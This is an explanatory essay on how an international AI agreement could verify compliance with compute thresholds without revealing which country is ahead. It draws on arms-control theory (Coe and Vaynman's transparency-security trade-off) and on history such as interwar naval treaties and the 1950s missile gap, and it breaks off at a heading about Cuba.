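# Verifying AI agreements without revealing who is ahead

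## What an AI agreement would check, and what the checks tell a rival

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are doing what they promised. An AI agreement would probably cover the largest and most capable systems, called frontier models, and the two most important parties would be the United States and China. Each would want proof that the other was not cheating. Each would also like to know how advanced the other's AI is, but would prefer not to reveal its own progress. Checking for cheating without revealing progress is hard, because inspectors who can determine whether a state cheated can usually also estimate how much computing power it has.

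### Chips, training runs and thresholds

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, in which they feed the program huge quantities of text, images or other data, and software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the program's answers. A training run is one such process. Training requires a vast amount of simple arithmetic, so developers use AI chips, processors that specialise in it, such as Nvidia's H100. Thousands of linked chips make a cluster, and a data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research institute RAND and others, that frontier development tends to take several months and that by early 2025 it was approaching the use of hundreds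 of thousands of chips.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which an agreement requires a state to declare a training run, opens the run to monitoring, or forbids it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce such rules, points out that negotiators could also write the threshold in FLOP per second. A limit on total FLOP applies to a job, and even a modest cluster can exceed it by running for longer, whereas a limit on FLOP per second applies to the equipment, whatever it is running.

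An agreement might monitor compute (how many chips a country has, and where), training runs (what the chips did), or the capabilities of finished models (what they can do under test). Compute is the easiest to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several reasons: training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, large clusters are hard to hide, inspectors can count chips, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Baker and colleagues note that for a simple cap on chips, inspectors would need only a declaration of ownership and a search for hidden clusters. A rule about training runs requires more checking, since the same chips may also be used to answer customers' questions or run a climate simulation. A rule about capabilities requires testing the model itself.

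The things that are easiest to check are furthest from what governments worry about. Governments worry, for example, about a model that helps a terrorist build a weapon, and a count of the FLOP used in training is only a proxy for that danger. The proxy is imperfect because newer reasoning models improve by computing for longer while they answer, with no new training run. It remains useful mainly because a big training run takes months and draws a lot of power, so others can see signs of it before the model exists.

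Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to gather evidence. Some, which they class as national technical means, need no help from the state under suspicion. These include another state's own satellites, sensors and interception, as well as customs records and whistleblowers. Others depend on the suspected state admitting inspectors to its data centres and chip factories, or on chips that report their own location and use.

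### One declaration, field by field

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China may carry out a training run above a set amount of computation only if they declare it in advance and open it to monitoring. Laboratories and cloud companies keep records that they cannot secretly alter. A joint technical secretariat receives narrowly specified reports, compares them with chip inventories, and asks for managed access (inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets) when something looks wrong. Each country may train models as large as it likes, provided the other gets warning. Daley calls this reference case deliberately demanding, and he assumes rather than shows that both governments would value the warning enough to accept the rule.

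Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and one of the two countries files this declaration.

| Field | Declared value | What a rival can work out from it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 100,000 | How much equipment the state can put on one job |
| Speed of each chip | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | Roughly which generation of chip it can buy or make |
| Utilisation | 40% | How well its engineers keep the chips busy |
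| Duration | 90 days | How soon a new model is due |

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that the run actually gets; chips lose the rest while they wait for data and for each other. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The utilisation figure and the threshold are assumptions made for this example. The chip speed is about that of an H100 on 16-bit numbers, but manufacturers quote different speeds for the same chip depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Baker and colleagues use 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for an H100 in their cost estimate. At that speed the same run comes to 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a treaty would have to specify which speed counts.

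Either way, the run is above the threshold, which is the only part of the declaration that matters for the agreement. This is the compliance signal, the one fact the check is meant to establish. Everything else in the table is collateral information, meaning anything a check reveals beyond the compliance signal.

A rival can learn quite a lot from the declaration. From the chip count and speed, it can work out that the cluster peaks at 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second on a single job. With the utilisation figure, it can also calculate that the cluster passes the threshold after about 29 days and could deliver about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twelve times the threshold, in a year of continuous running. If the rival's own engineers manage only 30% utilisation on identical chips, they learn that they would need 120 days for a run the other side plans to finish in 90. Because the declaration is made in advance,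 the rival also learns when the run is planned.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of technical monitoring options, observes that companies renting out computing power already record chip types, chip-hours, network layout and power draw for commercial reasons. Most of the information needed for a declaration therefore already exists, at least where a commercial provider runs the cluster, but giving any of it to a foreign power would be new.

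The obvious remedy is for the state to send the single word and keep the rest. The difficulty is that the other side has no reason to believe it. Baker and colleagues, borrowing from the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach to nuclear material, say that a verifier must check declarations for both correctness and completeness, and they divide the work into four questions:

- Did the declared run happen as described?
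- Did it obey whatever rules applied to it?
- Did the known clusters do anything else on a large scale?
- Are there clusters that nobody has declared?

In the reference case the last two questions matter most, because the central violation is a run that a state keeps secret. A complete answer has to account for every large cluster in the country, including those that are idle or doing harmless work, so a search for one forbidden run can come close to a national inventory.

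Baker and colleagues would address this by having the state feed its records into equipment that both sides trust, which at the strictest setting would output only a yes or a no. They acknowledge that a verifier might want more output when a result is unclear, and that each addition could leak information. But even with a one-word answer, a state that answers "above" tells its rival that it can mount a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP and is about to. If the negotiators set the threshold close to the frontier, that alone would be new information for the rival.

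### The lead and the recipe

A rival who reads the declaration learns about the state's standing, which is how far a state or laboratory is ahead of or behind its rivals in AI compute or capability. The rival does not learn how to build the model, because the table contains no weights, training data or code. Utilisation comes closest to a technical secret, but it reveals only how well some of the engineering works, not how to reproduce it.

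A project can keep its achievements secret, its techniques secret, or both, and an agreement can preserve one kind of secrecy while giving up the other. The Manhattan Project kept both kinds during the Second World War. After August 1945 the world knew that the United States had an atomic bomb, but the American government still guarded much of the detail of how to make one. An AI laboratory might likewise publish its test scores and keep its training methods secret. A competitor would then know the size of the lead without knowing how the laboratory had gained it.

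Much of the writing on confidential verification is mainly concerned with protecting techniques, and this affects what it treats as sensitive. Baker and colleagues regard declarations of who owns AI chips as less sensitive than declarations of how the owners use them, since the latter would contain a laboratory's weights and algorithms. That ranking makes sense for protecting techniques, but it may well be the wrong way round for hiding who is ahead. A list of clusters and their sizes shows almost directly where a country stands in compute, whereas weights that stay inside a sealed machine need not reveal anything about how far ahead or behind it is.

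Daley's account of what a monitor might pick up includes secrets about both standing and technique. The secrets about standing are how quickly a state can mobilise compute and where its bottlenecks lie, and the one about technique is how a frontier laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process. He also lists which facilities support national-security work. That doesn't quite fit either category, but a government might guard it more closely than the others.

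Compute is also an uncertain guide to whose AI is more capable. A laboratory with better algorithms gets a stronger model from the same number of FLOP, so a country that declares 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could be behind one that declares half as much. The declaration gives a rival's analysts an estimate, which they would combine with everything else they knew.

### What a rival might do with the answer

A government that discovers it is narrowly behind may rush to catch up by buying more chips, putting its engineers on longer hours, and skipping safety tests that would delay it by a month. If it discovers that it has a long lead, it may take the time to be careful. Or it may hold out for terms that freeze the gap, while the country behind asks for access to better chips as a condition of signing. An intelligence service that learns which laboratory is ahead could also target that laboratory's weights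 for theft, and a planner could use the location of the largest cluster to choose a target for sabotage. Baker and colleagues consider the possibility that an adversary would use ownership declarations to choose military targets. They reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite an analogous risk.

It is much harder to say which of these responses a given disclosure would provoke. Officials' statements show that governments care about relative position. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring data centres, quotes him to show why verification matters. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories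 had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports him saying, four days after the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own. A Chinese declaration of chip numbers and speed would let Washington test that estimate. If the figures were higher than expected, Beijing could reasonably fear that tighter limits would follow.

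### No agreement yet, and four views of the problem

As of early December 2026, no agreement of this kind is in force. Washington and Beijing have a dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence", as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September. In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The White House also has an AI accord with American companies that includes auditors and deadlines, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of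 AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials discussed its implementation on 3 December. That accord gives China no means of checking anything.

The tools are also unfinished. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, describe mechanisms of varying maturity in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* and say that practical, mutually acceptable arrangements will need more research and testing.

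People who take the dilemma seriously disagree about what follows from it. Daley starts from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because of a transparency–security trade-off, in which monitoring close enough to catch cheating also shows the other side what it can exploit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, by contrast, suggests that a common, trusted source of information about AI capacities and trajectories would reduce tension between states. Advocates of strategic ambiguity want a state to keep its rivals unsure of its capabilities, so that none of them can confidently act on the size of the gap. Others believe a state can prove its compliance without revealing its standing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), for example, proposes narrow-purpose verification hardware in each side's data centres and a jointly verified facility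 to run the checks in private.

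## The view that showing one's standing prevents agreement

The most developed argument for this view comes from political science and is about weapons in general. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why two rivals seldom negotiate the outcome that an arms race would bring them, when doing so could in principle save them the money they would spend on the race. The world's governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, roughly 2.2% of world output. The usual explanation is that each rival fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete. A state could remove the fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, so they want to know why states refuse to do this.

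Their answer is the transparency–security trade-off, which they set out as a formal model.

### How the model works

The model has two states, a monitor and a state that might arm. They are bargaining over a set of disputed issues, which are worth one unit in each period. A period runs as follows:

1. The monitor either takes a costly action, which ends the game, or offers a division of the disputed issues for that period.
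2. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If it accepts, it decides in private whether to invest in arms. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes public at once, since a newly armed state wants to bargain with its new strength.
4. If the investment fails, the monitor detects the attempt with probability τ before the next period begins. There are no false alarms.

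The costly action could be an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or a matching arms build-up. In an AI agreement, "arming" might be a secret training run above the compute threshold, and the costly action might be an export ban or a crash programme to catch up.

Without a deal, the second state stays closed and arms, and the monitor either tolerates this or acts. Coe and Vaynman point out in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the state stays closed because openness would leave it worse off in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which everyone expects.

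In a deal, the monitor makes more generous offers and the monitored state refrains from arming. In a closed deal, the monitor relies on its own intelligence, such as spies and satellites. In an open deal, the monitored state helps by admitting inspectors, permitting overflights or filing reports, which raises τ.

### The two requirements

An open deal has to satisfy two inequalities, which make up Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 3. With single letters in place of their subscripts, the transparency requirement is

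δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k.

δ is the weight that both states put on the next period relative to this one. S is the surplus from a deal, or how much more the two states get together than if it collapsed. N is what conflict is worth to the monitored state once it has armed, and P is what that state gets if the monitor catches and punishes it. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, because a state that cheats forfeits the surplus if the investment succeeds (and becomes public) or if it fails and the monitor notices. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. A closed deal must meet the same condition with a lower τ, and with P equal to what the state would get with no deal.

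The security requirement is

1 + δM − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

M is what conflict is worth to the monitor while the other state is open, and C is what the monitored state gets with no deal. The monitor is tempted to exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by arming more effectively. The monitored state can protect itself by shutting the inspectors out and starting to arm. A deal has to give each side at least as much as it would get from these alternatives, and the total to share is only 1/(1 − δ), the discounted value of all future periods. The 1 appears because the monitored state can cheat only after it has accepted the current period's offer, so that period's value is already settled. M is multiplied by δ because the monitor has to wait until the next period to exploit the openness.

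More openness raises τ, which makes the first inequality easier to satisfy, but it also raises M, which makes the second harder. The transparency requirement therefore sets a minimum level of monitoring, and the security requirement sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal can meet both requirements.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring instead gave away nothing useful, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. This implies that distrust alone cannot block an agreement, because enough inspection would overcome it.

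### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented. δ is 0.9, so the total to share is 10, and λ and k are both 0.2. Conflict is worth 5.6 to the monitor and 3.9 to the monitored state, so it destroys 0.5. Once armed, the monitored state would get 7 from conflict.

Arming is worth trying, since its cost of 0.2 is less than the expected gain of 0.9 × 0.2 × (7 − 3.9) = 0.558. Repeated attempts would cost about 0.71 on average before one succeeded. If the monitor tolerated them, the two states would have about 9.29 to divide, which is less than the 9.5 they can get between them from conflict. By the condition in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, conflict therefore follows if there is no deal.

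If the monitor can detect nothing from outside, a closed deal fails because the expected gain from cheating, 0.358, exceeds the expected loss, 0.09. If the monitored state opens up, and openness τ moves sτ of conflict value from it to the monitor, where s is the value transferred per unit of openness, the transparency requirement becomes τ ≥ 0.268/(0.36 − 0.18s) and the security requirement becomes sτ ≤ 0.102.

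| Value given away (s) | Monitoring needed (τ at least) | Monitoring that is safe (τ at most) | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | any level | Yes |
| 0.08 | 0.78 | any level | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.51 | No |

The deal is no longer possible once s exceeds about 0.13. Peace saves 0.5 in this example, but the monitored state could shut out the inspectors and begin arming, which is worth about 4.30 to it, compared with 3.9 from conflict. The deal must match that 4.30, which uses up 0.40 of the 0.5. Only the remaining 0.10 is available to keep the monitor from exploiting what it sees, so a leak worth little more than that is enough to prevent the deal.

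The result also depends heavily on how fast a state can arm. If λ is halved to 0.1 with nothing else changed, the failing case with s = 0.2 needs a τ of only about 0.09 and is safe at any level of openness. For AI, the outcome therefore depends on how much of a secret training run a state could finish before its rival reacted, as well as on how much the inspectors learned.

Coe and Vaynman's appendix also covers agreements that put inspectors in both countries, as a treaty between the United States and China would. A deal exists if the trade-off is mild enough for both states, and none exists if it is too severe for either one. A state with little to hide therefore can't make a deal possible by sharing more of its own data if the trade-off is too severe for the other state.

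### Warships, soldiers and aircraft between the wars

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three settings that together account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The period between the world wars is the most useful for separating the two requirements. The great powers tried to limit navies, armies and air forces during that period, and succeeded only with navies.

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large warships, and neither provided for inspections. The British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. A battleship took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies and newspapers would report it long before it was ready. A shipyard might add a little tonnage undetected, but that hardly mattered. This closed deal held until the mid-1930s,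 when political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon the treaties.

Land and air forces were harder to check from outside, so a deal to limit them would have needed inspectors. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and British officials noted that France could draft skilled mechanics from civilian trades straight into its air force. They also worried about "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation". American negotiators ruled out limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended and military use began.

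British and French officials thought the Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles effectively. France wanted inspections as part of any wider agreement, but Britain would not accept them on its own territory. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which Britain could accept only as long as other countries did not know. The following year the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to defend France against German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if it saw how poorly equipped Britain was to keep it. The Americans worried instead that visits would show Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines.

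This is good evidence that officials thought in these terms, because they gave their reasons in internal papers as well as in public. Coe and Vaynman also considered whether the powers were instead trying to ban offensive weapons and spare defensive ones, and found little support for this in the British and American documents. But they can judge how severe the trade-off was only by what officials said about it, and officials can exaggerate. A navy has its own reasons for keeping foreigners out of its storehouses. Before the INF Treaty of 1987, Soviet leaders came to suspect that their generals were objecting to inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

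Coe and Vaynman note that the powers could also have limited land forces by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked such a ban, but it would have done enormous damage to the civilian economy. A cap on all large AI clusters, whatever they were running, would be the nearest equivalent today. It would be easier to inspect than a rule about training runs, but commercial users would bear much of the burden. Unless outsiders could count the chips themselves, the state would also have to declare the number, which would reveal its standing in compute.

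### Does the theory apply to standing?

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off covers any information that would help the monitor in a conflict, including standing, and their historical cases mix standing with other kinds. The low British stocks are clearly a matter of standing, but the layout of the Philippine defences would show an attacker where to strike. Iraq, their best-known case, obstructed inspectors largely because Saddam Hussein believed that what the inspectors saw would help the United States overthrow him. The failure of those negotiations is therefore weak evidence about whether hiding who is ahead would have helped.

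Standing plays even less of a part in the model than in the cases. Both states know everything about the game except whether the second one has secretly invested. Each knows how well the other would do in a conflict, so neither doubts who is stronger. Inspection makes the monitor better off in a conflict, but not by correcting a mistake about the balance of power. Anyone applying the theory to standing has to say what a government could do better once it knew the figures.

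A government that learned its rival had 100,000 chips on one job, after guessing 50,000, could probably use the figure to size its own build-up or to tighten export controls where they would do the most damage. That counts as arming more effectively, so M would rise and the trade-off would apply. If the figure confirmed the guess, M would hardly move. A reasonable estimate of s for a chip declaration would need to start from what the government receiving it already knew and what it could do with the new information.

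In 1951 CIA analysts assessed what a mutual count of American and Soviet forces would reveal. Coe and Vaynman quote their warning that each side would pick up "collateral" information on economic conditions, weapon quality, training standards and equipment upkeep. Much of this information comes close to revealing a side's standing. The analysts expected the United States to gain more of it, because Soviet society was so closed, but they thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research. They recommended limits on inspection, even though they thought only unrestricted access would make Moscow disclose everything.

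Coe and Vaynman assume that inspection never helps the inspected state, because that state would already have revealed anything to its advantage, with or without a deal. This is plausible for a warship, because a government can invite the foreign press to look at it, but the assumption is harder to defend for standing than for most other secrets. A government that announced it had 100,000 advanced chips in one building might not be believed without a check. If it was stronger than its rival supposed, inspection could make an attack or a race look less attractive to the rival, which would lower M. However, Coe and Vaynman cite other formal work in which a state hides even its strength, because the opponent would otherwise prepare countermeasures. The effect could therefore go either way, depending on whether the rival's estimate had been too high or too low.

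They also describe a way to avoid the trade-off, in which a third party would inspect everything and report only whether the state was complying. In practice, they say, a state may doubt that the third party is impartial, or fear that its adversary has infiltrated the inspection team, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

### Whether a data centre is more like a missile silo or a fermenter

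The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the variation with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Low distinguishability raises the transparency requirement because inspectors need to see more. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When it is high, the security requirement is harder to meet because inspectors who came to look at one thing also see many others.

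They applied this scheme to 24 technologies, some of which changed character over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses, kept apart from others | Many uses, mixed in with others |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Moderate prospects: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Moderate prospects: production of nuclear material | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953 |

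Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a dead zone. Of the five technologies in it, only biotechnology is covered by an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they regard as flawed because of its verification problems. A technology can still be open to control when its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, as the production of nuclear material shows. The same plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb, so inspectors need close access. But they learn little there about the rest of the country's forces, so states have been willing to let them in.

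The scheme is persuasive, though placing a technology in it takes judgement. Vaynman and Volpe class aircraft as easy to distinguish, while the officials of 1921 thought civil and military aviation were too close to separate. Their data does not cover AI chips, because Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors. They say most of the technologies they excluded would have fallen in the dead zone, but they warn against counting the lack of treaties on these as support for the theory, since states had little to gain from limiting them.

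Daley, who applies the scheme to AI, thinks that large computing clusters fall between missile silos and biotechnology. Like a silo, a cluster is a big fixed installation that outsiders can find. But it also has many uses, like a fermenter that can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The same cluster can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

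Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about an agreement on superintelligence, meaning a system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because AI's military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and both will be everywhere. But a project to build superintelligence, they argue, would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and its product would not yet be in use or integrated into the economy. A state could keep the training clusters apart from computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn little else. Satellites would reveal nothing that adversaries did not already know, so monitoring by satellite would involve no trade-off with secrecy.

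The argument about satellites is sound, but satellites can show only that a very large data centre exists, not what its chips are doing. A monitor would need records from inside to learn that, and then Daley's point about mixed uses applies again. Keeping military work elsewhere would help, but it would still leave the commercial work exposed, along with the cluster's speed and reliability. Katzke and Futerman's claim about integration concerns the finished superintelligence, whereas inspectors would be looking at chips, networks and software that are already in wide use. Katzke and Futerman accept in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites, or if better algorithms made the runs much smaller.

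Their second argument would hold even if a data centre proved hard to read. They think racing to superintelligence is so dangerous that a state would not want to race if it thought its rival was holding back. The dangers they cite are war, loss of control of the system and the collapse of democratic checks at home. In their illustrative numbers, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With those payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival is also holding back exceeds one in nine. Very modest verification would then be enough, and states could tolerate a good deal of leakage to get it.

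By this argument, a government that believes the dangers are as large as Katzke and Futerman say would have little temptation to cheat, in Coe and Vaynman's terms. But a government that expected to control the system, and to gain a lasting advantage from having it first, would value racing alone at much more than 2. If it valued racing alone at more than 10, it would race even if it were certain that its rival was not racing. Inspecting a data centre can't settle this disagreement, which is about what governments think superintelligence would do for them.

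### Who decides how much checking is enough

The minimum level of monitoring discussed so far comes from an equation, but Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, as Daley summarises it, suggests that politicians set it in practice. The known limits of instruments and the resources evasion requires narrow the range of reasonable opinion, but they do not determine how much remaining risk a government should accept.

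Her subject includes the negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Early in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven. Some inspection was useful because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a calculation. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Opponents of a complete ban also emphasized that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it.

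Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic quarrels over verification are bitter because inspection is dangerous. If inspection revealed nothing sensitive, each government could accept whatever level the other side's greatest sceptics demanded, and the quarrel would end. This argument works for sceptics whom some level of inspection would satisfy, but not for those who dislike the agreement itself and raise their demands each time the other side meets them.

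The historical record can't fully separate the two accounts. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in their appendix that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe on its own territory, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and leave Washington with the moral high ground. The archives would show the same refusal whether or not a sincere offer could have succeeded. American agencies argued over whether to make such proposals in 1984, while preparing for talks on chemical weapons. The Office of the Secretary of Defense supported unimpeded access to all government-owned facilities. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States should not make proposals it could not accept.

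Daley thinks that in AI the two problems would make each other worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see. This leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter checks, and those demands make the other state more afraid of espionage. Improved AI could speed this up, since the same analysis that helps a monitor find a forbidden training run also helps it draw conclusions from harmless data. Daley expects the arguments to focus on the compute threshold: how large a secret run the monitors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Engineers can estimate what each answer would require inspectors to see, but not whether Congress or the Chinese leadership would accept it.

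## The view that rivals should know where they stand

Coe and Vaynman count whatever an inspector learns as harmful to the state under inspection. Other writers worry more about what governments do when they can't observe each other at all. A government that doesn't know how far a rival has got tends to plan for the worst plausible case. It then builds more than it needs, the rival responds, and each side takes the other's response as proof that it was right to worry.

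The political scientist Sarah Kreps applies this reasoning to AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. She thinks the most dangerous time is the approach to AGI, when everyone knows that something important is coming but nobody can tell how close the others are. In her view, rivals who could follow each other's progress through test results and the scale of training runs would be less likely to misjudge each other in a crisis. She would prefer a fast, visible advance to a slow, hidden one. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is itself the danger, because it leads developers to cut corners on safety.

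Kreps draws her historical support from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply unsure of each other. The episode that best fits her argument is the missile gap, when the United States spent about four years fearing a Soviet lead that did not exist.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The first two Sputnik satellites followed that autumn. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* (1958), the future president warned of a "gap" in which American missiles would lag dangerously behind, and expected the worst years to be 1960 to 1964. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed to have "organized the mass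 production" of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history, reports that the agency's analysts accepted his claim as fact in a paper that June.

The American intelligence agencies agreed on their main forecast in February 1960, though the Air Force dissented. Parkinson and Potter compare both the forecast and the dissent with the numbers that analysts established later.

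| Date | Actual number of Soviet ICBM launchers | Agreed forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agreed forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The analysts had estimated what the Soviet Union could build, basing the low end of their range on the capacity of one factory and the high end on that of two. The Air Force's intelligence chief believed Moscow was seeking decisive superiority, while most of his colleagues thought it would settle for enough missiles to deter an attack or to strike first if war seemed certain.

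There were reasons for doubt at the time. An expert panel had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test flights by the summer of 1959 and counted only 25. In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they found no trace of such an effort. The Air Force replied that the agencies were looking in the wrong places. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so, as Day recounts in *Of myths and missiles*, Air Force generals could go on claiming that there were missiles in the areas the planes had missed.

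The search for evidence then caused a crisis when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. A summit meeting in Paris collapsed two weeks later. With the flights over, the agencies couldn't agree on a forecast. In August they offered three, of 200, 400 and 700 ICBMs by mid-1963, and added 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say served the interests of the individual armed services.

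Later that month a satellite from the secret CORONA programme returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. They showed less detail than the U-2's but covered far more ground, and by the summer of 1961 analysts had used them to identify two ICBM complexes. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had meanwhile told his handlers that Khrushchev's missile programme was largely a bluff. Analysts also came to understand that the Soviet Union had deployed so few ICBMs because its first model was cumbersome, ran on fuel that crews could not store in it for long, and was about to be replaced by a better one.

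The agencies' new estimate, dated 21 September 1961, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The State Department's published text, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), shows that the analysts still had good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely areas. Even so, they correctly forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. The Air Force dissented again and forecast about 250.

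### Telling Moscow that Washington knew

A month later the Kennedy administration made its confidence public. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told a meeting of businessmen in Virginia that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. He said that even after a surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. Time's *Our Real Strength*, which printed long extracts, reported that Kennedy had approved the speech. Gilpatric also hinted at how Washington knew, saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value, a line quoted in Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed*.

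Gilpatric explained the speech's purpose 25 years later in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). The administration wanted to convince Moscow that it would stand firm over Berlin, and to persuade its NATO allies to build up their conventional forces. He thought that using the figures in public made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier. He claimed less about its effect on Moscow, and the speech didn't calm Berlin at once, since American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie within a week.

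Kennedy's Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, told him that the missile gap was a "myth" that had done "great harm", in a conversation that the JFK Library played at its *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. The false alarm also contributed to the deployment of American missiles in Europe, according to the Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*.

But the American build-up continued after the truth came out. In the same speech, Gilpatric said the administration had sped up the delivery of Polaris missile submarines and enlarged production capacity for the Minuteman, a new ICBM. He recalled in 1986 that the Air Force had first asked for several thousand Minutemen and then for two thousand, and that Kennedy's advisers settled on one thousand. He said the Air Force wanted so many partly because it feared falling behind the US Navy. Better information about the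 Soviet Union removed one argument for more missiles, but it couldn't resolve the rivalry between the Air Force and the Navy.

### Did the exposure lead to Cuba?

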